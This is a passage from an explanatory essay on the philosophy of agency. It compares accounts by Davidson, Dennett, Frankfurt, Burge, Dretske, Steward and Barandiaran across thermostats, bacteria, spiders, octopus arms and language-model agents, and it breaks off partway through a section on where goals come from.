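# Agency in animals, humans and AI systems: its components, its degrees, and whether it can be increased in machines

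## What philosophers and engineers mean by an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely being moved, and an agent is a system that has this capacity. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in adult humans. Computer scientists use the word "agent" for programs that carry out tasks, and it is far from clear that the two groups mean the same thing. In May 2026 IVADO, a Canadian research consortium for artificial intelligence (AI), brought both groups together for a symposium on agency. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that Daniel Weinstock of McGill University opened the day by asking whether they mean the same thing by the word. The symposium did not settle the question, and the organisers had not expected it to.

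In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change in something else, as a fire does to the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls agency in this sense "virtually everywhere". The dispute is about a narrower sense, which writers usually introduce by contrasting what a thing does with what happens to it.

### Doing and happening

A stone rolling down a hill, a spider walking across a table and a person raising an arm to stop a bus all move, but only the spider and the person control their movements. The slope and gravity account for the stone's whole path. The spider's leg movements serve to get it from one place to another. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses the spider, an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, to illustrate a low-level kind of doing that falls well short of deliberate human action.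 The person has also chosen her goal after some assessment of her options, and she knows, without having to watch herself, that she is signalling and why.

The same outward movement can be something a person does or something that merely happens to her. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. A woman's arm may rise because she is hailing a bus, or because someone tickles her in her sleep. *The Problem of Action*, from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives another example. You trip and fall downstairs. Buster, who has noticed how much sympathy you got, skilfully throws himself down the same stairs, and his fall is an action even though it looks like a second accident.

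The verb "to do" doesn't help much either, since coughing, blushing and thrashing about in a seizure are also things people do, in a weak sense. Even a single activity can include both things an animal does and things that happen to it. In an example from a paper at Minds Online, an online philosophy conference, a macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from spot to spot until a bright object at the edge of its view captures its attention. The macaque controls the first shifts of attention, but the last one happens to it.

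### The standard theory of action

To explain how the raised arm differs from the tickled arm, most philosophers start from an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963. They agreed that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description.

In Davidson's example, someone comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she does not know is there. On Davidson's view, she has made one movement, which can be described as flipping the switch, turning on the light or alerting the burglar. She did not alert the burglar intentionally, but it is still something she did, because the same movement was intentional under the other two descriptions. A sleeper's twitch is not an action, because it is not intentional under any description. Alvin Goldman counted alerting the burglar as a separate act generated by flipping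 the switch, but he also held that unintentional action derives from intentional action.

The next step is to say what makes a movement intentional. Davidson's answer was a "primary reason", meaning a desire for some end together with a belief that this action will serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, in its current version, illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Both pairs of belief and desire would make sense of his trip. Only one of them explains it, and Davidson argued that the difference must be causal: the haircut pair brought about the trip and the soda pair did not. Put together, this gives a definition:

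> An event is an agent's action if and only if, under some description, the agent's beliefs and desires make sense of it and cause it in the right way.

The causal half of this view comes from Davidson. Anscombe's own work became the starting point for the main rival view, which holds that a special kind of practical knowledge, rather than a cause, makes an action intentional. Other philosophers explain actions by their purposes and deny that purposes reduce to causes.

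Two parts of the definition have caused trouble. The first is its list of mental states, beliefs and desires. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet go for months without taking any step towards seeing one. Something else has to settle the matter, and most philosophers now think it is an intention, a separate mental state that beliefs and desires help produce but that is not just the two combined. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) admits that he had expected intending to be the easy case and found it the hardest.

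The other problem is the phrase "in the right way". Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a second man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire have caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he has not acted. Some philosophers reply that the mental state must keep guiding the movement while it happens. A climber letting go on purpose would have adjusted his movement if the rope had turned out to be sticky, whereas the spasm would have been the same. This seems right about the climber, but it repairs the definition by adding guidance, which the spider already had. Davidson doubted that anyone could complete the definition, and wrote of his own paper that the central request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

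### Where animals and machines fall outside it

The theory fits adult humans well because they can usually answer the question "Why did you do that?" by naming a want and a belief. The spider cannot answer that question, and it is hard to say which belief it is supposed to have about the table.

Philosophers disagree about how to tell whether animals have beliefs and desires. Davidson held that only creatures with a language have them in the relevant sense, which excludes all non-human animals. Others attribute such states to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. This test does not always settle the question, because, as Kim Sterelny has argued, behaviour explained by a desire, which represents the thing wanted, can sometimes be explained equally well by a drive, which need not represent anything. For Anscombe and Davidson, an agent must also be able to combine beliefs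 and desires as premises and draw a practical conclusion.

Machines raise the same issue. If, as Daniel Dennett proposed, attributing beliefs and goals is appropriate whenever it predicts behaviour successfully, there is no obvious reason not to attribute them to a computer. Most defenders of the standard theory also require that the system actually have internal states that represent the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "far from obvious" that artificial systems do.

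Some human behaviour also fits the standard theory poorly. A driver changing gear or a jazz musician in the middle of a solo does not seem to consult a belief for each movement. Defenders reply that the driver's habits serve an intention to get somewhere. This is a fair reply about the driver, but it does not help explain creatures that may have no such intentions. It is reasonable to conclude that the standard theory describes intentional agency, which is one important kind, and that simpler kinds may exist.

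### The engineering definition

Engineers define an agent by how it interacts with its environment, without reference to its mind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, the parts it acts with, to change them. Most later definitions keep these elements and add an objective that the agent acts towards.

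A thermostat is an agent under this definition, which does not require belief, learning or complexity. Its thermometer is a sensor, the boiler switch is an effector, and the temperature set on the dial is the objective.

Some other definitions are narrower. In 1997, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda" and so as to affect what it will sense later. The thermostat does affect what it will sense later, but the agenda seems to be the householder's. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues reserved "agentic" for systems that keep working towards goals over an extended period without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. The thermostat does not meet this definition, because its manufacturer specified its one rule. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel look for increasingly complex goal-directed action, across several domains and with limited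 outside control. They do not require humanlike mental states, since a robot may cross a room and do complicated things in it without humanlike beliefs about the room.

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, think that even very simple systems can have some claim to be called agents. They grant that a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic element of agency, a disposition to respond to a stimulus, but add that this is not much. They see more agency in the larva of a sponge, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor itself. A grain of sand in the same current might follow a similar path, but the larva uses what it senses and its own resources to get something done. On this view, the larva can properly be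 called an agent, but the word conveys very little until one adds which capacities the larva has.

### Three levels of agency

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, argued at the IVADO symposium that debates about AI go wrong by treating agency as a single thing that a system either has or lacks. He distinguished three levels, each of which includes the one before. The requirements below follow Facal's summary of his talk; the spider, the bus and the craving are illustrations.

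| Level | What it requires | Illustration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal agency | Goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment, adaptive autonomy | The spider crossing the table |
| Intentional agency | Also beliefs, desires and intentions, with which the agent represents the world and pursues outcomes it prefers | The person signalling to the bus |
| Rational agency | Also reflection on itself, and the capacity to revise its beliefs and desires in the light of reasons | An adult who examines a craving and decides to be rid of it |

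The standard theory of action describes the middle level of agency. Whether a thermostat reaches even the lowest level depends on what "adaptive autonomy" requires. If it means changing how one acts when circumstances change, a thermostat does not have it, because it follows a single fixed rule.

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues used "minimal agency" in a stricter sense, which requires an organism to maintain itself through metabolism, so bacteria qualify but no present machine does. This may turn out to be the right view of agency, but Sebo's looser sense is more useful as a starting vocabulary because it doesn't settle by definition whether machines can be agents.

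Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand, rather than whether AI systems are "really" agents. He also warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than people, since biology and upbringing strongly shape people's aims too. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argued at the symposium that the models behind today's chatbots have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and are not agents in any meaningful sense.

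### Terms for AI systems

In *reinforcement learning*, a system adjusts its behaviour to raise the total reward it receives over time. It repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number as its reward. Actions that tend to lead to more reward become more likely, so nobody has to tell the system which actions are good. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself. Chai and Railton recount that its developers found it improved as they removed human input. Researchers in this field call the learner "the agent" by convention, whether or not it would count as an agent in the philosophical sense.

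A *language model* is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve tasks, often by reinforcement learning, but on its own it produces only text.

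An *LLM agent* is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and a task. The software that supplies these is the *harness*; Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such additions scaffolding. Suppose the task is to find out why a program crashes. The harness gives the model the task and a list of the tools it may use. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input. The model then proposes a change, and the harness makes the change, runs the program and feeds back the result. The loop continues until the model marks the task as done or the harness stops it. The model's output has effects in the world, and those effects return to the model as something like perception. A bare model and the same model inside a harness are therefore different candidates for agency, and it matters which of them a claim is about.

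Agency is also easy to confuse with intelligence, consciousness and moral agency. Intelligence is flexible skill at solving problems. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has impressive skill in a narrow area but takes no actions beyond its predictions. Consciousness is subjective experience. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, argued at the symposium that many of the kinds of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require it. Moral agency is the capacity to answer for right and wrong, which the spider lacks.

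That leaves four questions. Does agency consist of control over one's own movements, goals of one's own, representations of the world, responsiveness to reasons, or some combination of these? Does it come in degrees, and if so, on one scale or several? How do existing machines compare with animals on each component? Can engineers increase a machine's agency gradually, or does a system at some point cross a line from merely running to acting?

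## The simplest agents: thermostats, bacteria and spiders

Nobody doubts that an adult human can act, so philosophers usually ask which of her movements are actions. With a bacterium, we first have to ask whether it can act at all. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls these the problem of action and the problem of agenthood, and points out that philosophers have rarely discussed the second.

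Applying several accounts of agency to the same cases helps show what the least demanding account should require. The cases here are a thermostat, a swimming bacterium, a plant, a spider and the arm of an octopus. The bacterium is the hardest to judge without studying it closely, because it looks purposeful but has no brain.

### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* cannot steer, but it swims towards sugars and away from some harmful substances, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The cell has several long filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which typically lasts about a second. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random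 direction.

The cell is too small to compare the sugar at its front with the sugar at its back reliably. Instead, it compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago:

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind sugar. The more they bind, the less the cell makes of an internal signal that causes the motors to reverse.
2. A slower reaction chemically modifies the receptors until the signal returns to its usual level. Because this reaction lags behind, the state of the receptors reflects the recent past and works as a short memory.
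3. If the cell is swimming towards more sugar, the binding keeps ahead of the modification. The signal stays low, the motors reverse less often, and the run lasts longer.
4. If the sugar is no longer increasing, the cell goes back to tumbling at its usual rate or faster, and soon tries another direction.

Runs towards the sugar last longer than runs away from it, so the bacterium drifts towards the sugar even though each new direction is random. If the sugar moves, the bacterium will reach it by another path. It has no record of where the sugar is, although it seems to be pursuing a goal. If an experimenter suddenly adds sugar evenly to the water, the bacterium makes longer runs for a while, even though no direction leads to more sugar.

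The philosopher Fermín Fulda thinks bacteria are too adaptive to count as mere machines but lack a thinker's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. He considers them agents because they respond to affordances, the opportunities their surroundings offer. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, so anyone explaining agency has to identify a relevant difference between bacteria and thermostats or accept that there is none.

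### Dennett and the intentional stance

Daniel Dennett comes close to accepting that there isn't one. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, you use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that it will work as designed, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

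Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. The method works on people, spiders and even clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" that a danger has passed. It works a little on thermostats, and on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come. Dung uses a similar test in *Understanding Artificial Agency* and concludes that all living things have goals in this minimal sense. A pocket calculator does not, because it does not keep seeking or restoring any state.

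Dennett uses a lectern to answer the worry that everything passes this test. We could say that the lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But he argues that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, so attributing the belief gives us no new power to predict.

Robert Nozick raised a more serious objection. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do by tracking our particles. They wouldn't need to attribute beliefs to us, which suggests that beliefs exist only for observers who can't predict behavior from physics. Dennett answers with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't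 see this have missed a real pattern. On this view, we choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

This seems right about the stockbroker, but it is less convincing for the thermostat, because an engineer who understands the switch misses very little by ignoring its "beliefs". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett proposes a *unity condition*, on which talk of wants should bring together behaviours that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and a single chemical explanation is unlikely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else. The thermostat seems to fail the condition, because one mechanism covers everything it does. Chemotaxis considered alone probably fails too, since a single signalling pathway accounts for it.

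Dennett calls the thermostat a "degenerate" case. It has no concept of heat, and the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank. He imagines giving it, step by step, an eye that can spot shivering people, facts about geography such as Winnipeg being cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature. So for Dennett, a thermostat and a person differ greatly, but only in degree. Computer scientists have since turned his idea into formal measures of goal-directedness.

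### Frankfurt and Burge on who is in control

Harry Frankfurt asked who or what controls a movement. A spider's legs may move because it is walking, or because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling the strings. The philosophy course *Mind and Reality* sets out Frankfurt's argument roughly like this:

1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. It is the same contrast as in human lives.
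3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do.
4. So intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in humans either.

Frankfurt concluded that an action is behaviour under the guidance of an agent.

Step 3 may not be true of every spider. In an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, Helen Steward describes what Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson saw in an Australian rainforest when they watched a *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. After several failed attempts to lure another spider from the centre of its web, the *Portia* went out of sight for about an hour. It reappeared on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. This suggests that it had a plan. Frankfurt's argument can survive even if *Portia* makes plans, because it needs only one creature that guides its movements without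 intentions, and a less capable spider would do. Step 2 is more vulnerable, because the argument assumes that the spider's case does more than resemble ours, and a defender of the standard theory can deny that.

Frankfurt also needs a way to tell guidance by an animal from guidance by some part of it. He noticed that when a person's pupils widen in dim light, a mechanism inside her controls the widening, but she does not widen them.

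Tyler Burge's test for *primitive agency*, as Wong quotes him, is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not purely from a sub-system. This includes a spider's walk but not the widening of a pupil. Burge thinks that some single-celled organisms qualify too.

The obvious objection is that it is unclear what a single cell's "central capacities" could be, since it has no central nervous system and a bacterium does not even have a nucleus. The best reply is that a capacity is central because of what it does, so it does not require a particular organ. In *E. coli*, many receptors feed one internal signal, which reaches all the motors, so the cell runs or tumbles as a unit. But a thermostat also connects its sensor to its switch. Burge's definition excludes thermostats because it covers only organisms, a restriction that theories tying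 agency to self-maintenance try to justify.

### Dretske and learning

Fred Dretske drew the line at learning. On his account, as Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, a system's output is an action if three conditions hold:

- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
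- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet and finds that it tastes good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when that state occurs. Dretske says that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the pecking is governed by thought because what the state represents helps to explain why the bird pecks.

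A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but its manufacturer made that connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, inherited the connection between its internal state and that change. Chemotaxis probably fails to count as action for the same reason. The receptors of *E. coli* adjust within seconds, but the cell does not learn that rising sugar calls for longer runs. A spider can act on what it has learned, but a web it spins purely by instinct would not count as an action, which is hard to accept.

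Dennett objected to the requirement that an agent's internal states come from learning, asking why it should matter whether learning or evolution produced a state if it does the same job either way. One answer is that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. The bird, for example, has learned something about pellets that its ancestors did not pass on. This is a better answer than saying that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, since whether they are is part of the dispute.

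Butlin agrees that an agent must learn but thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, has internal patterns that correlate with pandas and has learned to output "panda" in response. It meets the three conditions but pursues no goal. Butlin would add that an agent must learn to use the effects of its outputs on what it encounters next.

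### Floridi and Sanders, and the octopus's arm

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of agent that requires neither mental states nor free will. They propose three tests:

- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

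Floridi and Sanders apply these tests at a *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer has chosen to describe. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, but it is neither autonomous nor adaptable, because it responds only when the temperature changes and its rule stays fixed. *E. coli* is interactive, and it is autonomous because it tumbles even when nothing around it changes. Whether it is adaptable depends on the description. If you track only the sugar and the swimming, the same concentration leads to long runs at one moment and shorter runs at another, so the rule seems to change. If you also track the chemical state of the receptors, one fixed rule explains both. Floridi and Sanders accept that agenthood is relative in this way, so their tests cannot settle whether the bacterium is an agent apart from a chosen description.

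Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that some things that are clearly not agents pass the tests. His example is the arm of an octopus. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, its arm has to bend at the right points to bring the food to the mouth, which is hard for a limb without bones. Figà-Talamanca reports experiments in which the arm's own nerves, not the brain, determined where it bent. The arm also seems to store movement patterns that the animal learned from experience. So it responds to stimuli, moves without instructions from the brain and adapts.

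Figà-Talamanca still denies that the arm is an agent. If a severed arm picked up food with exactly the same movement it made when attached, there would be no mouth for the food to reach, and we could not tell from the arm alone whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or just twitching. We can make sense of the movement only by looking at the whole octopus. He says that the arm lacks *functional unity*, the capacity of one system both to generate its own goals and to pursue them. By this standard, the octopus's brain is not an agent on its own either. He says the same of existing AI systems, whose goals come from their designers and users.

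One objection is that the same reasoning would rule out a sailor at the wheel. She is clearly an agent, but her steering makes full sense only as part of the crew's navigation. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can recognise her steering as intentional without knowing anything about the rest of the crew, whereas we cannot say this of a compass.

The reply works for the sailor, but the argument about the arm is weaker than it looks. A movement may be controlled even if we can't tell what it is for. The argument depends mostly on the requirement that an agent generate its own goals, which defenders of artificial agents reject. Burge's test gives a simpler reason to exclude the arm, which is that it is only part of an organism. We can reasonably think of the arm as a very capable part of an agent.

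### Steward and the power to settle

Steward's account has the most demanding standard for control. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. Copper sulphate has a *one-way power* to dissolve, because in water it cannot do anything else, whereas a person has a *two-way power* to raise her arm, because she can raise it or not in exactly the same circumstances. For Steward, only things with two-way powers are agents. She prefers to say that an agent "settles" what happens rather than "chooses" it because, as Philosophy Now explains, a bodily movement can settle something too.

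Plants fail this test, because a green plant in the right conditions can only photosynthesise. Steward thinks spiders pass, because instinct gives *Portia* the aim of eating other spiders but *Portia* itself settles how to pursue that aim. She considers sponges and the single-celled paramecium poor candidates for agency, according to a reader's notes on her book on the blog merjet46.

The main objection is that brains are made of cells and chemicals, which have only one-way powers. If the state of the spider's nervous system fixes what it does next, the spider could not have done otherwise in those exact conditions, and neither could we. Steward replies that two-way powers are harder to dismiss once we see them as having evolved in many animals with competing goals, rather than as a special exception for humans. This answers the charge of special pleading, but it doesn't show how a two-way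 power could arise from parts that lack one. No experiment could check whether the spider could have done otherwise, because that would require putting the same spider in exactly the same state twice.

Chance alone would not be enough either. Even if nothing determined whether a bacterium tumbles in the next second, that would not make the tumble up to the bacterium.

### The accounts compared

Burge's account seems the best starting point for living things, since it can include the bacterium and exclude the arm without depending on how an observer describes them. Its weakness is that it excludes machines by definition. In the table, "probably" marks a verdict that seems to follow from an account but that its author may not have stated.

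| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Plant | Spider | Octopus's arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennett: attributing goals predicts behaviour | Barely | Probably | Yes, a little | Yes | Probably |
| Frankfurt: the agent guides the movement | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Burge: the whole organism coordinates its behaviour | No | Probably | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
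| Dretske: learning gives internal states their role | No | Probably not | No | Probably, for learned behaviour | Unclear |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Probably not | Depends on the description | Depends on the description | Probably | Yes, according to Figà-Talamanca |
| Steward: the power to settle what happens | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes | Unclear |

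## Whether an agent's goals must be its own

Tyler Burge does not count thermostats as agents because they are not organisms, and Figà-Talamanca does not count an octopus's arm as an agent because it does not generate its own goals. Some philosophers of biology connect these two requirements. They argue that organisms have goals of their own because they must keep producing and repairing themselves, and that a system without such goals cannot act. If they are right, an AI system could become much more capable and still not be an agent.

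### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde looked for what a number of definitions from robotics and AI had in common. They concluded that an agent is at least a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They turned this description into three conditions.

The first is *individuality*. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do it. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think most robots are similar, in that they count as single things because their parts hold together mechanically and a designer finds the whole useful. If every agent's identity depended on an observer, we would have to ask what made the observer a single thing, and so on without end.

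The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the agent must be the source of its interactions. This is harder to define than it sounds. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. We might look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings, but someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it look much the same for most of the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent sometimes changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other. They express this in three equations, in which S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how the two interact:

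- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E). The agent's state changes in a way that depends on both states.
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E). So does the environment's state.
- Δp = H_T(S). For a limited time T, the agent's state changes p, which is one part of the conditions Q.

The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike, and only the third gives the agent a special role. For the diver, p includes the solid ground under her feet. She removes it by jumping, and gravity pulls her down.

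The third condition, *normativity*, is that an agent must regulate its interactions by its own goals or norms, so that it can succeed or fail to meet them. A planet does not satisfy this condition, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremor, but the tremor is not an action because she does not regulate it by any goal of her own.

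Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
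| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, where this depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The qualification in the last row matters because, in the basic mechanism of chemotaxis, the receptors control the motors by the same rule whether or not the cell is short of food. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a footnote that a subsystem acts on the agent as an external constraint if it applies a fixed norm whatever state the agent is in. So a bacterium seems to be a clear case of an agent only if its metabolic state affects how it swims.

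### How a cell maintains itself

The bacterium's norms are supposed to come from self-maintenance, the continual production and repair, by a system's own activity, of the parts and conditions it needs to exist. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how this works in a free-living cell:

1. Metabolism uses nutrients to make the cell's large molecules, including its proteins and the fatty molecules of its membrane.
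2. The proteins fold into their working shapes and the fatty molecules assemble into a membrane. This requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell.
3. The membrane and the transport proteins in it maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. They also let in the nutrients that metabolism needs, and the cycle continues.

If any one of these processes stops, the others eventually stop too. Like a candle flame, a cell lasts only as long as energy flows through it. But the cell makes the structures that keep it going, while the flame does not make the wick that channels its fuel.

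Barandiaran and colleagues build their full definition on this pattern. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. This explains how norms can exist without anyone imposing them. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of what it needs to keep existing. A thermostat has no such needs, since a cold room does not harm it.

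The definition does not mention metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the processes in the network could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk also notes that the three conditions do not require an agent to be alive, and she uses this approach to argue that systems combining people and machines can be autonomous agents.

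### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency* (2024, since revised), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because it does not produce or sustain itself. It depends on people to keep it running and to set up its environment. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The text being processed differs from one conversation to the next, the model is a fixed set of operations that transform the text, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

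Barandiaran and Almendros think a language model also fails the normativity condition. Nothing the model does puts its own existence at risk, and its developers decide what counts as an error during training. They accept that its output is "purpose-structured", because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and that later training keeps the output within limits people find acceptable. But they say the model has no concern for whether it succeeds. As evidence, they point out that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it used to be. They report that developers now build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which can therefore correct some mistakes without being asked. They could still reply that the standard the model uses to correct itself came from its training.

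Barandiaran and Almendros reach a mixed verdict on interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, although its own earlier tokens are part of what it responds to. An LLM agent shapes its own input more, especially if it also plans, evaluates its own work or exchanges messages with other models. For example, an agent that writes a plan, searches the web and then reads the results has greatly changed its own later input. They compare such a system to something rolling downhill that can reshape the slope as it goes. They conclude that the additions increase asymmetry but do not supply individuality or normativity, so an LLM agent is not a genuine agent either.

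Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call language models "interlocutor automata", machines that can take part in a conversation without having purposes. According to Facal, Barandiaran still held at the 2026 IVADO symposium that AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency. He and Almendros do not rule out, however, that some digital system could turn out to be an agent.

Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning and cognitive science at Humboldt University, applied similar conditions and reached a less negative verdict. She told the symposium that a reinforcement learning system has rudimentary forms of all three: it is distinct from its environment, influences it, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Each of these is limited, because designers choose the reward and decide where the system ends and its environment begins. She concluded that such systems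 have agency-like capacities to varying degrees.

### The argument from assigned goals

We can put the general argument against artificial agents as follows:

1. An agent's goals must be its own.
2. A system's goals are its own only if they arise from its self-maintenance.
3. Designers and users assign the goals of AI systems, so these goals do not arise from self-maintenance.
4. Therefore, AI systems are not agents.

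Jaeger defends a very similar argument. An organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. A self-driving car may choose its own route, but it drives on behalf of whoever set its destination. Jaeger thinks the same is true of a language model, because its developers gave it the task of completing text, however general that task is.

Jaeger does not think a robot body would help. In a cell, the genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions the genes do not specify. In a sense, the cell's software and hardware therefore produce each other. A computer keeps the two separate so that the same machine can run many programs, and putting it in a robot does not change this. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate a self-producing system but argues that the simulation would remain isolated from the physics of the machine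 running it. He expects artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, to come from a biological laboratory.

Jaeger also claims that algorithms cannot cope with ambiguous, badly defined problems. This claim has not held up well. Barandiaran and Almendros, who largely share his view of agency, grant that language models can explain jokes and hold open-ended conversations. The case against artificial agents should therefore rest on self-maintenance rather than on limits to their competence.

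In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion with less emphasis on how an organism produces itself. They accept Floridi and Sanders's tests of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but also require a system to direct itself towards its own goals, as a bacterium does when it navigates in order to survive. They argue that AI systems fall short because they optimise objectives that someone specified in advance and cannot adapt to new contexts. Their case against LLM agents rests mainly on the first reason, because the second does not fit these agents well. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different repair is adapting to its situation, at least for the length of the task.

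Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because both had their values imposed by others and cannot critically revise them. But someone with such an upbringing still acts when she cooks a meal or crosses a road, though she may lack *autonomy*, the capacity to direct her life by values she has examined and accepted. Their comparison is meant to show that AI systems lack autonomy, and it would not support the stronger claim that these systems are not agents at all. Formosa and colleagues leave open that future systems could have basic agency without being conscious.

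### Where goals come from

Premise 1 is plausible, but it is unclear what it means for a goal to be an agent's own. A courier who delivers a parcel because a dispatcher told her to is clearly acting, even though the goal came from someone else. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a norm can come from outside as long as the agent makes it her own, which means that she acts on it, can succeed or fail by it, and is affected by the result. If the courier fails, she may lose her job or think less of herself. They would argue that a language model loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer.

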